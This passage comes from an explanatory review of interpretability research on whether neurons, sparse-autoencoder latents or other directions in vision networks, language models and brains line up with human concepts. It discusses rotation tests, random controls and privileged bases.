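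They measured accuracy with mean average precision, which is 1 if every classifier ranks all positions that show its concept above all positions that don't. For networks trained on scenes, the classifiers scored 0.625 on AlexNet, 0.691 on VGG-16, 0.784 on ResNet18 and 0.804 on ResNet50. Concepts were easier to read off along directions in the newer networks, but these scores don't measure whether the networks' neurons matched concepts better.

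Zhou and colleagues used these directions to explain predictions. A network's last layer has a list of weights for each category, such as "living room", and that list is a direction. They approximated it as a sum of concept directions, adding one concept at a time and allowing only positive amounts. For one living-room prediction, "wall" contributed 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, but 40.2% remained unexplained. For a topiary-garden prediction, 46% was unexplained. So even 660 labelled directions can miss much of what the network uses.

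Using only object and part labels, Doumanoglou and colleagues fitted the same kind of directions to their ResNet18 and VGG-16 and compared them with neurons and with their own axes, which were learned without labels. The fitted directions had by far the best unique score, especially in ResNet18. The axes learned without labels had a better total score than the fitted directions, and in VGG-16 even the neurons did.

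This reversal follows largely from how the scores work. The supervised method gives each concept one direction, so its total and unique scores are the same. Neurons and unsupervised axes can match one concept several times, which raises only the total. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that concepts may have more than one direction each, as the separate groups of weights for near and faraway cars also suggest. Labels clearly help to cover as many named concepts as possible, though the supervised set also had more chances to cover new concepts because it had 660 directions and the others had 512.

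They chose perpendicular axes partly because they expected unrelated concepts to have unrelated directions. They checked this by measuring the angles between the supervised directions, which had not been constrained to be perpendicular. The average was 85.7 degrees in ResNet18 and 88.2 in VGG-16, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.8. But random directions in 512 dimensions also average 90 degrees apart, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so near-perpendicular angles are weak evidence that concepts form a rotated set of axes. The exceptions are more informative. The closest pair in ResNet18 was only 45.5 degrees apart, so no rotation could give both of those concepts their own axis exactly.

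### Scoring axes by how alike their top images are

Network Dissection can only score an axis on concepts that people have labelled. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) avoids labels by scoring an axis on the average similarity between the five images with the highest values on it. This score, called the interpretability index, mainly uses LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a trained network. The index has arbitrary units and its values here are negative, with higher values meaning more similar images.

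Klindt and colleagues checked the approach against an earlier experiment with human participants. Each participant saw the nine images that activated a neuron most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images would also activate it strongly. The researchers automated this choice by picking the image most similar to one of the top nine. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the match with people reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet50 but was worse in later layers. They therefore tested directions mainly in an early layer with 256 neurons, from a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

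They found directions with K-means, which sorts images into K groups with similar activations. Each group's average activation pattern gives one direction. These directions had an average index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder they trained (a method described below). Both methods did better than the neurons. Varying the number of groups from 128 to 512 made no difference.

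K-means has an advantage under this index because it finds groups of images that lie close together in activation space, and the index is higher for directions whose top images look alike. The top sentences in the BERT study looked coherent for a similar reason. But Klindt and colleagues also repeated the picture-choosing test with images from the middle of each axis's range, such as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The K-means directions still beat the neurons, whether the researchers measured similarity by colour, LPIPS or category label. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for labels.

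When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained network with its initial random weights, K-means directions again beat neurons. Much of the advantage may therefore come from regularities in the photographs, so it isn't evidence that training places concepts along those directions. Training did change what the directions picked up. Colour predicted the images best in the untrained network, while category labels did better in the trained one.

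The researchers also added together the activity of every pair of neurons in the layer. Most sums had a lower index than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction had a higher one. Neurons that already had a high index gained the least from being paired. This is consistent with some neurons already being good axes and others working better in combination.

K-means directions also beat single sites or neurons in two sets of brain recordings, one from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques and the other from 159 neurons in a face-processing area. Klindt and colleagues didn't test random directions in either the networks or the brains, so their results can't show where neurons fall between random directions and K-means ones.

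### More directions than neurons

A rotation of a 512-neuron layer has only 512 axes, too few for the 660 concepts that Zhou and colleagues fitted. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that aren't quite perpendicular. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table shows what happens when a later layer reads each direction and applies ReLU.

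| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Values on the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the output reproduces it exactly, because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. When two are present, each comes out at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. No rotation of the two axes could give each of the three features its own axis.

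Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, although superposition would produce them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that they can also occur in a network with random weights, whereas superposition is a claim about how a whole layer represents its features.

A sparse autoencoder is a search for such extra directions. It is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations, usually without labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write its two steps as

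z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

(in slightly different notation). The first step, the encoder, turns the list of activations x into a longer list z, whose entries are called latents. Each latent is a weighted sum of neurons followed by ReLU, so Network Dissection or any similar method could score it just like a neuron. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value. Training reduces

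‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which grows with the sum of the latents' values.

The two-neuron layer shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the decoder has learned the three directions above and has to rebuild the point (1, 0). The latent values 1, 0, 0 rebuild it exactly, but so do 2, 1, 1, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one with only one active latent. Some newer designs, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents.

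Neither version is designed to match human concepts. A sparse solution can split one concept over several latents or merge concepts that often occur together. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an autoencoder might split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies.

### Do autoencoders beat random directions?

Klotz and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in much the same way that Bau and colleagues tested neurons. They trained four autoencoder designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two recent image models, DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. The labels covered bird attributes in one image collection and everyday objects in another. For each label, they looked for the latent that was active on the images with that label. They scored the match with F1, which equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and so ranks matches in the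 same order as IoU.

The controls were purely random activations and an autoencoder with random weights. Each latent of an untrained autoencoder is essentially a random direction, so the second control is close to a random rotation. Both controls had clearly lower match scores than the trained autoencoders. Allowing up to three latents per label raised the trained autoencoders' scores further, much as using small groups of neurons raised scores in Net2Vec.

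They also made pairs of pictures that differed in one labelled attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. In trained autoencoders, the matching latents tended to switch on or off correctly, while both controls scored near zero on this test. This is good evidence that autoencoders find directions that match human labels better than random directions do, even in modern image models.

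On the bird attributes, however, every autoencoder scored well below directions fitted to the labels, so the models' outputs contained information about those attributes that no small group of latents captured. Adding latents also didn't always help. More latents mean more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Even after this correction, larger TopK autoencoders matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but they responded much less reliably to the edited pictures.

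Other measures failed the comparison with random controls. One, the monosemanticity score, is high if the images that activate a latent are similar to one another. It hardly changed between trained, untrained and random versions. Another, which checks whether neighbouring images stay neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, perhaps because random directions roughly preserve distances. The monosemanticity score is closely related to Klindt and colleagues' index, which is another reason for caution about their result. But Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all latents, and it wasn't designed to rate a whole autoencoder. Measures used on language models may fail in a similar way, judging by the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

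Measures that don't use random controls can also disagree with each other. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three designs of autoencoder on three image models and three collections of photographs, 27 combinations in all. Besides the monosemanticity score, they used an automated version of the kind of test people took in earlier studies. A program described small patches of each image in words. A language model used the descriptions to form a hypothesis about what activated a latent, then used that hypothesis to predict the latent's values on other images. The "prediction score" in the table is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

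| Autoencoder design | Average prediction score | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
| TopK | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

Matching pursuit had the best prediction score in six of the nine pairings of model and photographs, but the worst monosemanticity score in all nine. Used alone, the two measures could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which design is easiest to interpret.

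The prediction score depends on the content of the patch descriptions. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them, it dropped from 0.35 to about zero. The score also correlated at 0.62 with scores from 16 human participants, but that figure is based on 14 images and two latents, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score may reflect poor patch descriptions rather than a meaningless latent.

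Neither 2026 study includes neurons in its main comparisons. Chiaburu and colleagues cite three papers in which latents were easier to interpret than neurons, but all three are about language or protein models. Klindt and colleagues compared latents with neurons in vision models, but they used an index that random controls put in doubt. The evidence that trained latents beat random directions in image models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat neurons.

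### Is a direction the right unit at all?

All these searches assume that a direction keeps its meaning however strong the activation is. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argues that this can't be generally true in a network with ReLU. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − 3), where a is the value along some direction. It outputs 0 when a is 2 and 1 when a is 4, so the same direction has different effects at different strengths. In one experiment, the researchers gave a network a picture of a cougar and multiplied a hidden layer's activations by a growing factor, without changing their direction. The network began to classify the picture as a cheetah.

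"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes regions of activation space as the basic unit. Each later neuron divides the space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. These boundaries cut the space into many small regions, called polytopes, and within each one the rest of the network acts as a single linear calculation. The calculation is nearly the same in nearby polytopes, so a group of them might share one meaning even if no direction has only one meaning.

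The evidence for this view is mixed. When the researchers grouped nearby activations in GoogLeNet and GPT-2, an early language model, most groups seemed to have a single meaning. In a trained image network, boundaries were also slightly denser between images of different categories than between images of the same category. A third prediction, that the network would change its answer where boundaries are densest, held only in part, because many changes happened far from the origin, where there were few boundaries.

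Strongly scaled activations lie outside the range the network normally produces, so they may reveal little about how it uses a direction in practice, as the paper acknowledges. It also notes that the new category is often related to the old one, as a cheetah is to a cougar. Its search for directions found many in both networks that seemed to keep one meaning across different polytopes. Polytopes are also hard to use in practice. Their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers had no way to use them to break a network down into separate features. The researchers say they aren't sure the gains are worth it.

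The objection is still partly valid for concept labels. La Rosa and colleagues found neurons that matched different concepts at different strengths, as one would expect if strength matters as well as direction. But the objection applies to neurons, random directions and fitted directions alike, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of axis to another.

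## Why would training line concepts up with neurons, and does it happen in other networks?

The usual explanation is that a network applies its activation function, such as ReLU, to each neuron separately. This makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, so training may line concepts up with them rather than with other directions.

Since 2023, much of the research has tested whether separately trained networks end up with similar axes, rather than whether those axes match concepts, so its results support Network Dissection's finding only indirectly.

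### What ReLU does to a rotated layer

In a network without activation functions, the next layer's weights can cancel any rotation of a layer's output, so the neuron axes have no special role. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that researchers often use this argument to justify comparing networks with measures that ignore rotation. They object that the argument leaves out activation functions, which might favour some axes over others.

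Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for dogs and one for roads. The table gives their totals before and after ReLU at four image positions. It also gives the values if we first rotate the totals by 37 degrees, to new axes with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

| What the position shows | Totals | After ReLU | Rotated totals | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, −3 | 4, 0 | 1.4, −4.8 | 1.4, 0 |
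| Half-hidden dog | 2, −4 | 2, 0 | −0.8, −4.4 | 0, 0 |
| Road | −3, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Sky | −3, −4 | 0, 0 | −4.8, −1.4 | 0, 0 |

After ReLU, the half-hidden dog and the sky still have different values on the original axes, but on the rotated axes both become (0, 0), so every later layer produces the same output for both.

Training therefore has to arrange the totals so that ReLU mostly deletes things the task doesn't need. Whether ReLU does this depends on how the totals lie relative to the neuron axes. The example assumes one concept per neuron, but an arrangement that suits ReLU could also have neurons that respond to mixtures nobody can name.

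### Neurons that are active on their own

Klindt and colleagues extended the argument. The two neuron axes divide the plane of possible totals into four quarters. ReLU leaves points unchanged if both totals are positive and moves them to zero if both are negative. In the other two quarters, where one total is positive and the other negative, ReLU moves every point onto an axis. The dogs and the road in the table all end up on an axis this way.

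Three neurons divide the space into eight regions, according to whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. ReLU leaves one region unchanged, reduces one to zero, flattens three onto planes where two neurons are active, and collapses three onto single axes. In those last three regions, one neuron carries all the information. Klindt and colleagues therefore reasoned that neurons that are often the only active ones should be easier to interpret.

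They tested this by correlating each neuron's activity with the average activity of all the other neurons. Neurons that were more correlated with the rest had a significantly lower interpretability index, meaning their top images looked less alike. This fits the ReLU account, but it also fits other explanations. For example, a neuron that responds to something broad, such as brightness, would be active alongside many others and have varied top images. Klotz and colleagues' random controls also cast doubt on this kind of index.

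The argument for two or three neurons also doesn't carry over directly to a large layer. If each of 256 neurons independently had an even chance of a positive total, there would almost never be exactly one neuron with a positive total. The argument works for large layers only if most neurons are inactive most of the time, and the quarters alone don't explain why training would make them inactive.

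### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

If the neuron axes matter because of ReLU, a network shouldn't fully recover when someone rotates a layer's totals before ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues had already seen a large loss of accuracy in a small classifier. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports a more thorough test on a small convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

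The researchers rotated the first layer's totals at random, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the layers after it, and so on through the network. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and accuracy dropped significantly. Accuracy also dropped when they rotated only one layer, and it dropped more for later layers.

Rotating the trained layers increased the error about as much as replacing them with untrained layers that had random weights.

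This is good evidence that the orientation of a trained layer matters for the layers after it. It isn't evidence about human concepts, because the researchers measured only accuracy. The result also depends on freezing the rotated layer. If that layer could keep learning, it could change its incoming weights to cancel the rotation. So a network could have learned to use the rotated axes from the start, but once training has fitted a layer to one set of axes, another set won't work as well.

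### Moving the special axes

In an ordinary network, the activation function acts along the neuron axes, so it's hard to tell which of the two causes the alignment. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by building an activation function that acts along other axes. He started from tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In its simplest form, his version is

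σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ

where x is the list of totals and the b's are perpendicular directions that the researcher chooses. If the b's are the neuron axes, this is ordinary tanh, which turns the point (4, 3) into roughly (1, 1). If they are the rotated axes from the table, the same point becomes roughly (0.8, 0.6), because it lies on the first of those axes and the function only shortens it.

Bird used this function in small autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a picture after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The pictures were handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from CIFAR. He avoided other features of training that might favour particular axes, such as normalisation and optimisers that treat each weight separately. The main experiment also had no activation function before the middle layer, so the function couldn't directly push that layer's values towards the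 function's axes, and any alignment had to come from what the network learned.

Bird measured alignment by sweeping a cone, or "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane of two chosen axes and recording the share of activation points inside it. The cone usually extended about 26 degrees to each side of its centre. If the points cluster around the axes, the share peaks each time the cone passes an axis.

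In an autoencoder with 24 neurons in its middle layer, the share peaked at the activation function's axes after training, but not before. In a network with 10 neurons, Bird repeated the sweep with the neuron axes and with random ones, and neither gave comparable peaks. This is the most direct evidence for the account, because Bird changed the activation function, the supposed cause, and the alignment moved with it.

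However, the activations didn't always align with the function's directions. Some versions of the function used one more direction than there were neurons, spaced as evenly as possible. With these versions, activations clustered away from the function's directions in the small autoencoders but around them in the larger ones. With many more directions, the results varied from network to network. So the activation function seems to determine which directions matter, but not whether activations cluster around them or between them.

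Bird's evidence about concepts is much weaker. He hand-picked three axes from a CIFAR autoencoder and looked at how strongly photographs from each category registered on them. One axis seemed to separate sea and sky from woodland, another separated vehicles from pets, and the third may have responded to eyes. Bird calls these results preliminary and the interpretations subjective. He didn't use Broden, and his networks were tiny and used a form of tanh, so the experiments support the ReLU account of AlexNet only by analogy.

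### Why might batch normalisation reduce the number of detectors?

Bau and colleagues' guess was that batch normalisation lowered AlexNet's number of unique detectors by letting the network rotate its axes during training.

The guess is plausible but incomplete. Batch normalisation leaves ReLU in place, so the neuron axes still affect the computation. It also rescales each neuron separately, so rotating before it generally gives a different result from rotating after it. Batch normalisation itself therefore gives the neuron axes a special role, which may help explain why ResNet-50's neurons still did better than random axes.

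### Do separately trained networks end up with the same axes?

If activation functions push training towards particular axes, networks trained separately might arrive at similar axes. To test this, researchers need to compare two networks neuron by neuron. They can't pair neurons by position, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

The simplest way to compare two networks is to match each neuron in one with the neuron in the other that behaves most like it. Khosla and Williams show that this can mislead, using an example in which networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z has copies of all six. By this measure, X and Y each match Z perfectly. A wide network can look similar to very different networks because it has so many neurons to choose from.

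Khosla and Williams therefore developed "soft matching", which makes every neuron in both networks count equally. A neuron can divide its match among several partners, and the method finds the division with the highest average correlation. X and Y each score 0.5 with Z, which is more sensible because each lacks counterparts for half of Z's neurons. If two networks have the same number of neurons, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing.

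They then rotated one network's axes by increasing amounts and recalculated the score, as Bau and colleagues had done with concept counts. The score fell steadily in three comparisons:

- two ResNet20 classifiers that started from different random weights
- a ResNet20 and a VGG16
- networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10

The pattern held in both early and late layers. Separately trained vision networks therefore share axes to some extent, even when they differ in design or training data. But Khosla and Williams add that most hidden neurons have no meaning they can recognise.

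*On Privileged and Convergent Bases* seems to suggest the opposite. Its researchers trained pairs of ResNet20s from different random weights and looked for the best one-to-one pairing of their neurons. The match was far from perfect and hardly improved even in networks 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, the neurons of two untrained networks matched each other better than those of two trained ones. The researchers concluded that training doesn't lead to a unique set of axes.

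The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare a trained layer with a rotated copy of itself, which keeps all the distances between points. Trained and untrained networks differ in those distances as well as in their axes. Neurons in untrained networks may resemble one another because they all respond to basic properties such as brightness. Trained networks could then match each other less well overall than untrained ones do and still share more of their axes than chance would produce.

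Some of the differences between training runs seem to start in the early layers. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports that the later neurons of two networks matched much better when the first two blocks of one trained network were copied into the other and frozen, and the rest was trained from new random weights. This held for ConvNeXt and for a vision transformer. A later layer's axes therefore depend partly on the axes of earlier layers, which could differ from run to run for no important reason.

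### Axes shared with brains

Researchers can run the same rotation test on brain recordings, with each recorded cell or spot of tissue as an axis. De Varda and colleagues describe a 2026 study of this kind by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, which covers vision and hearing in both artificial networks and the sensory areas of the brain. The original axes matched across systems better than randomly rotated ones, and came fairly close to the best match any rotation could achieve.

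Directions that mix several recording sites may be shared even more widely. Klindt and colleagues analysed brain scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. They grouped photographs that produced similar brain activity in one person, then used the same groups to define directions in another person's activity. These directions matched across people and scanning sessions better than single voxels, which are small blocks of tissue containing many cells. Part of this advantage may arise because combining voxels averages out measurement noise. Klindt and colleagues didn't compare the voxels with random directions, so their result doesn't conflict with the rotation study.

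### Why language models are a harder case

A transformer language model stores a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). The model has a series of blocks, each of which computes an update from this list and adds it back to the list. Part of each block is a small network called an MLP, which applies an activation function to each of its neurons separately. The ReLU account therefore applies to MLP neurons in much the same way as to AlexNet's.

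This explanation doesn't apply to the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's blocks read from and write to, because no activation function acts on those numbers individually. The blocks read and write through weights, which could cancel almost any rotation of the list. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* cites a 2023 study by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah which found that transformers can learn to work with a residual stream that has no special axes. De Varda and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that ordinary transformers may still have special axes.

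One possible cause is Adam, a standard method for training language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. This makes the path of training depend on the choice of axes, even without an activation function. Suppose the error falls fastest when two weights change in the ratio 4 to 3. Plain gradient descent changes them in that ratio whichever axes we use, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotated the axes so that the fastest direction lay along one of them, Adam's first step would follow it exactly.

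De Varda and colleagues suggest that the MLP neurons could also contribute. If one axis of the residual stream gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may respond to the same things as those neurons. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

### Twelve language models under rotation

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, including several sizes of GPT-2 and two Llama models. The largest had about 3 billion weights, which is very small by 2026 standards. Three of the models were versions of Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and they showed much the same pattern as the others.

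The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's values for a set of sentences or words.
2. For each target, such as one axis of another model, find the axis whose values correlate with it most strongly on part of the data.
3. Measure the correlation between that pair on data held back from the search.
4. Repeat with the model's axes rotated at random, and average over ten rotations.

Step 2 is the simple kind of matching that Khosla and Williams criticised, but their objection is weak here because the original and rotated versions have the same number of axes. De Varda and colleagues also left out certain tokens, such as the first in each sentence, because their values were orders of magnitude larger than the rest in most models and had inflated the results.

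First they compared one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 comparisons. So most of the match doesn't depend on the original axes. Among hundreds of axes, even random ones, some will correlate with a given target.

They then used brain scans of people reading the same sentences, taking voxels from the brain's language areas as targets. Full rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in another. These correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. When the same people reread the same sentences, even the voxels selected as most reliable had an average correlation between readings of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second.

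### Do the axes match properties of language?

De Varda and colleagues also used linguistic properties as targets, because a match with another model or a brain doesn't show what an axis responds to. This part of their study is the closest to Network Dissection. Three of the five tests used pairs of examples, one acceptable and one not. For instance, "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" is acceptable, but the same phrase with "gems" isn't. The other two tests used people's ratings of about 13,000 words.

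| Property | Average advantage of original over random axes (correlation) | Models in which the original axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category for a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Link to senses such as sight and smell | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original axes had an average advantage over random axes for every property, so they better match things people can name. The grammar test combined 12 kinds of rule, and the advantage was statistically significant for eight of them. It was clearest for agreement and irregular forms.

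De Varda and colleagues also looked for the best rotation by fitting one to part of the data and testing it on the rest. It beat the original axes in all 12 models on every kind of target. For the brain scans, with all language voxels included, the original axes scored only about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation. They describe the gap as larger for linguistic properties and for other models. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

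A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic tests at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each test. This shows that one set of axes could serve every test, which is not very surprising because the tests contain only 23 separate targets and even the smallest of these models has 768 axes.

The researchers also fitted a weighted combination of axes to each linguistic property. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer axes in the original basis than after random rotation. This agrees with *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which compared small groups of neurons with random mixtures.

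### When do the special axes appear?

To test whether the architecture alone produces special axes, de Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia model through training. At 29 points, they compared two models of the same size that had started from different random weights. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of only 0.003 over random ones, which wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, the advantage had grown to 0.014.

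Most of that growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and it had not stopped by the last step. In the four larger sizes, the overall match between models rose early, then fell and only partly recovered, while the advantage of the original axes slowly grew. So two networks can match less well overall but share more of their axes, as the two studies of vision networks also suggested.

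This part of the study tracked only how closely the axes of different models match each other. It shows that training makes the axes more alike, but it does not show when they begin to match linguistic properties.

### Are vision networks different?

According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same axes for grammar, meaning and reasoning, which would leave fewer axes with a single role.

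The difference could also come from where researchers measured. Neurons in a typical convolutional network have an activation function, while the residual stream has none. Running the same test on MLP neurons would help separate these explanations. Meenakshi Khosla also co-wrote the soft-matching study, the 2026 study of vision and hearing, and the language-model study, so it would help if other groups repeated the tests.

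### Neurons inside the transformer blocks

Some researchers have returned to studying MLP neurons themselves, and De Varda and colleagues point to three examples from 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits, the chains of connected parts that produce a particular output. They found that circuits made of MLP neurons needed about as few parts as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP using features that are rarely active. Their main claim is that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly because these are already interpretable.

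If the circuit result holds up, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training a second network to find better directions. But a small circuit could still be hard to understand, because it might consist of a few polysemantic neurons.
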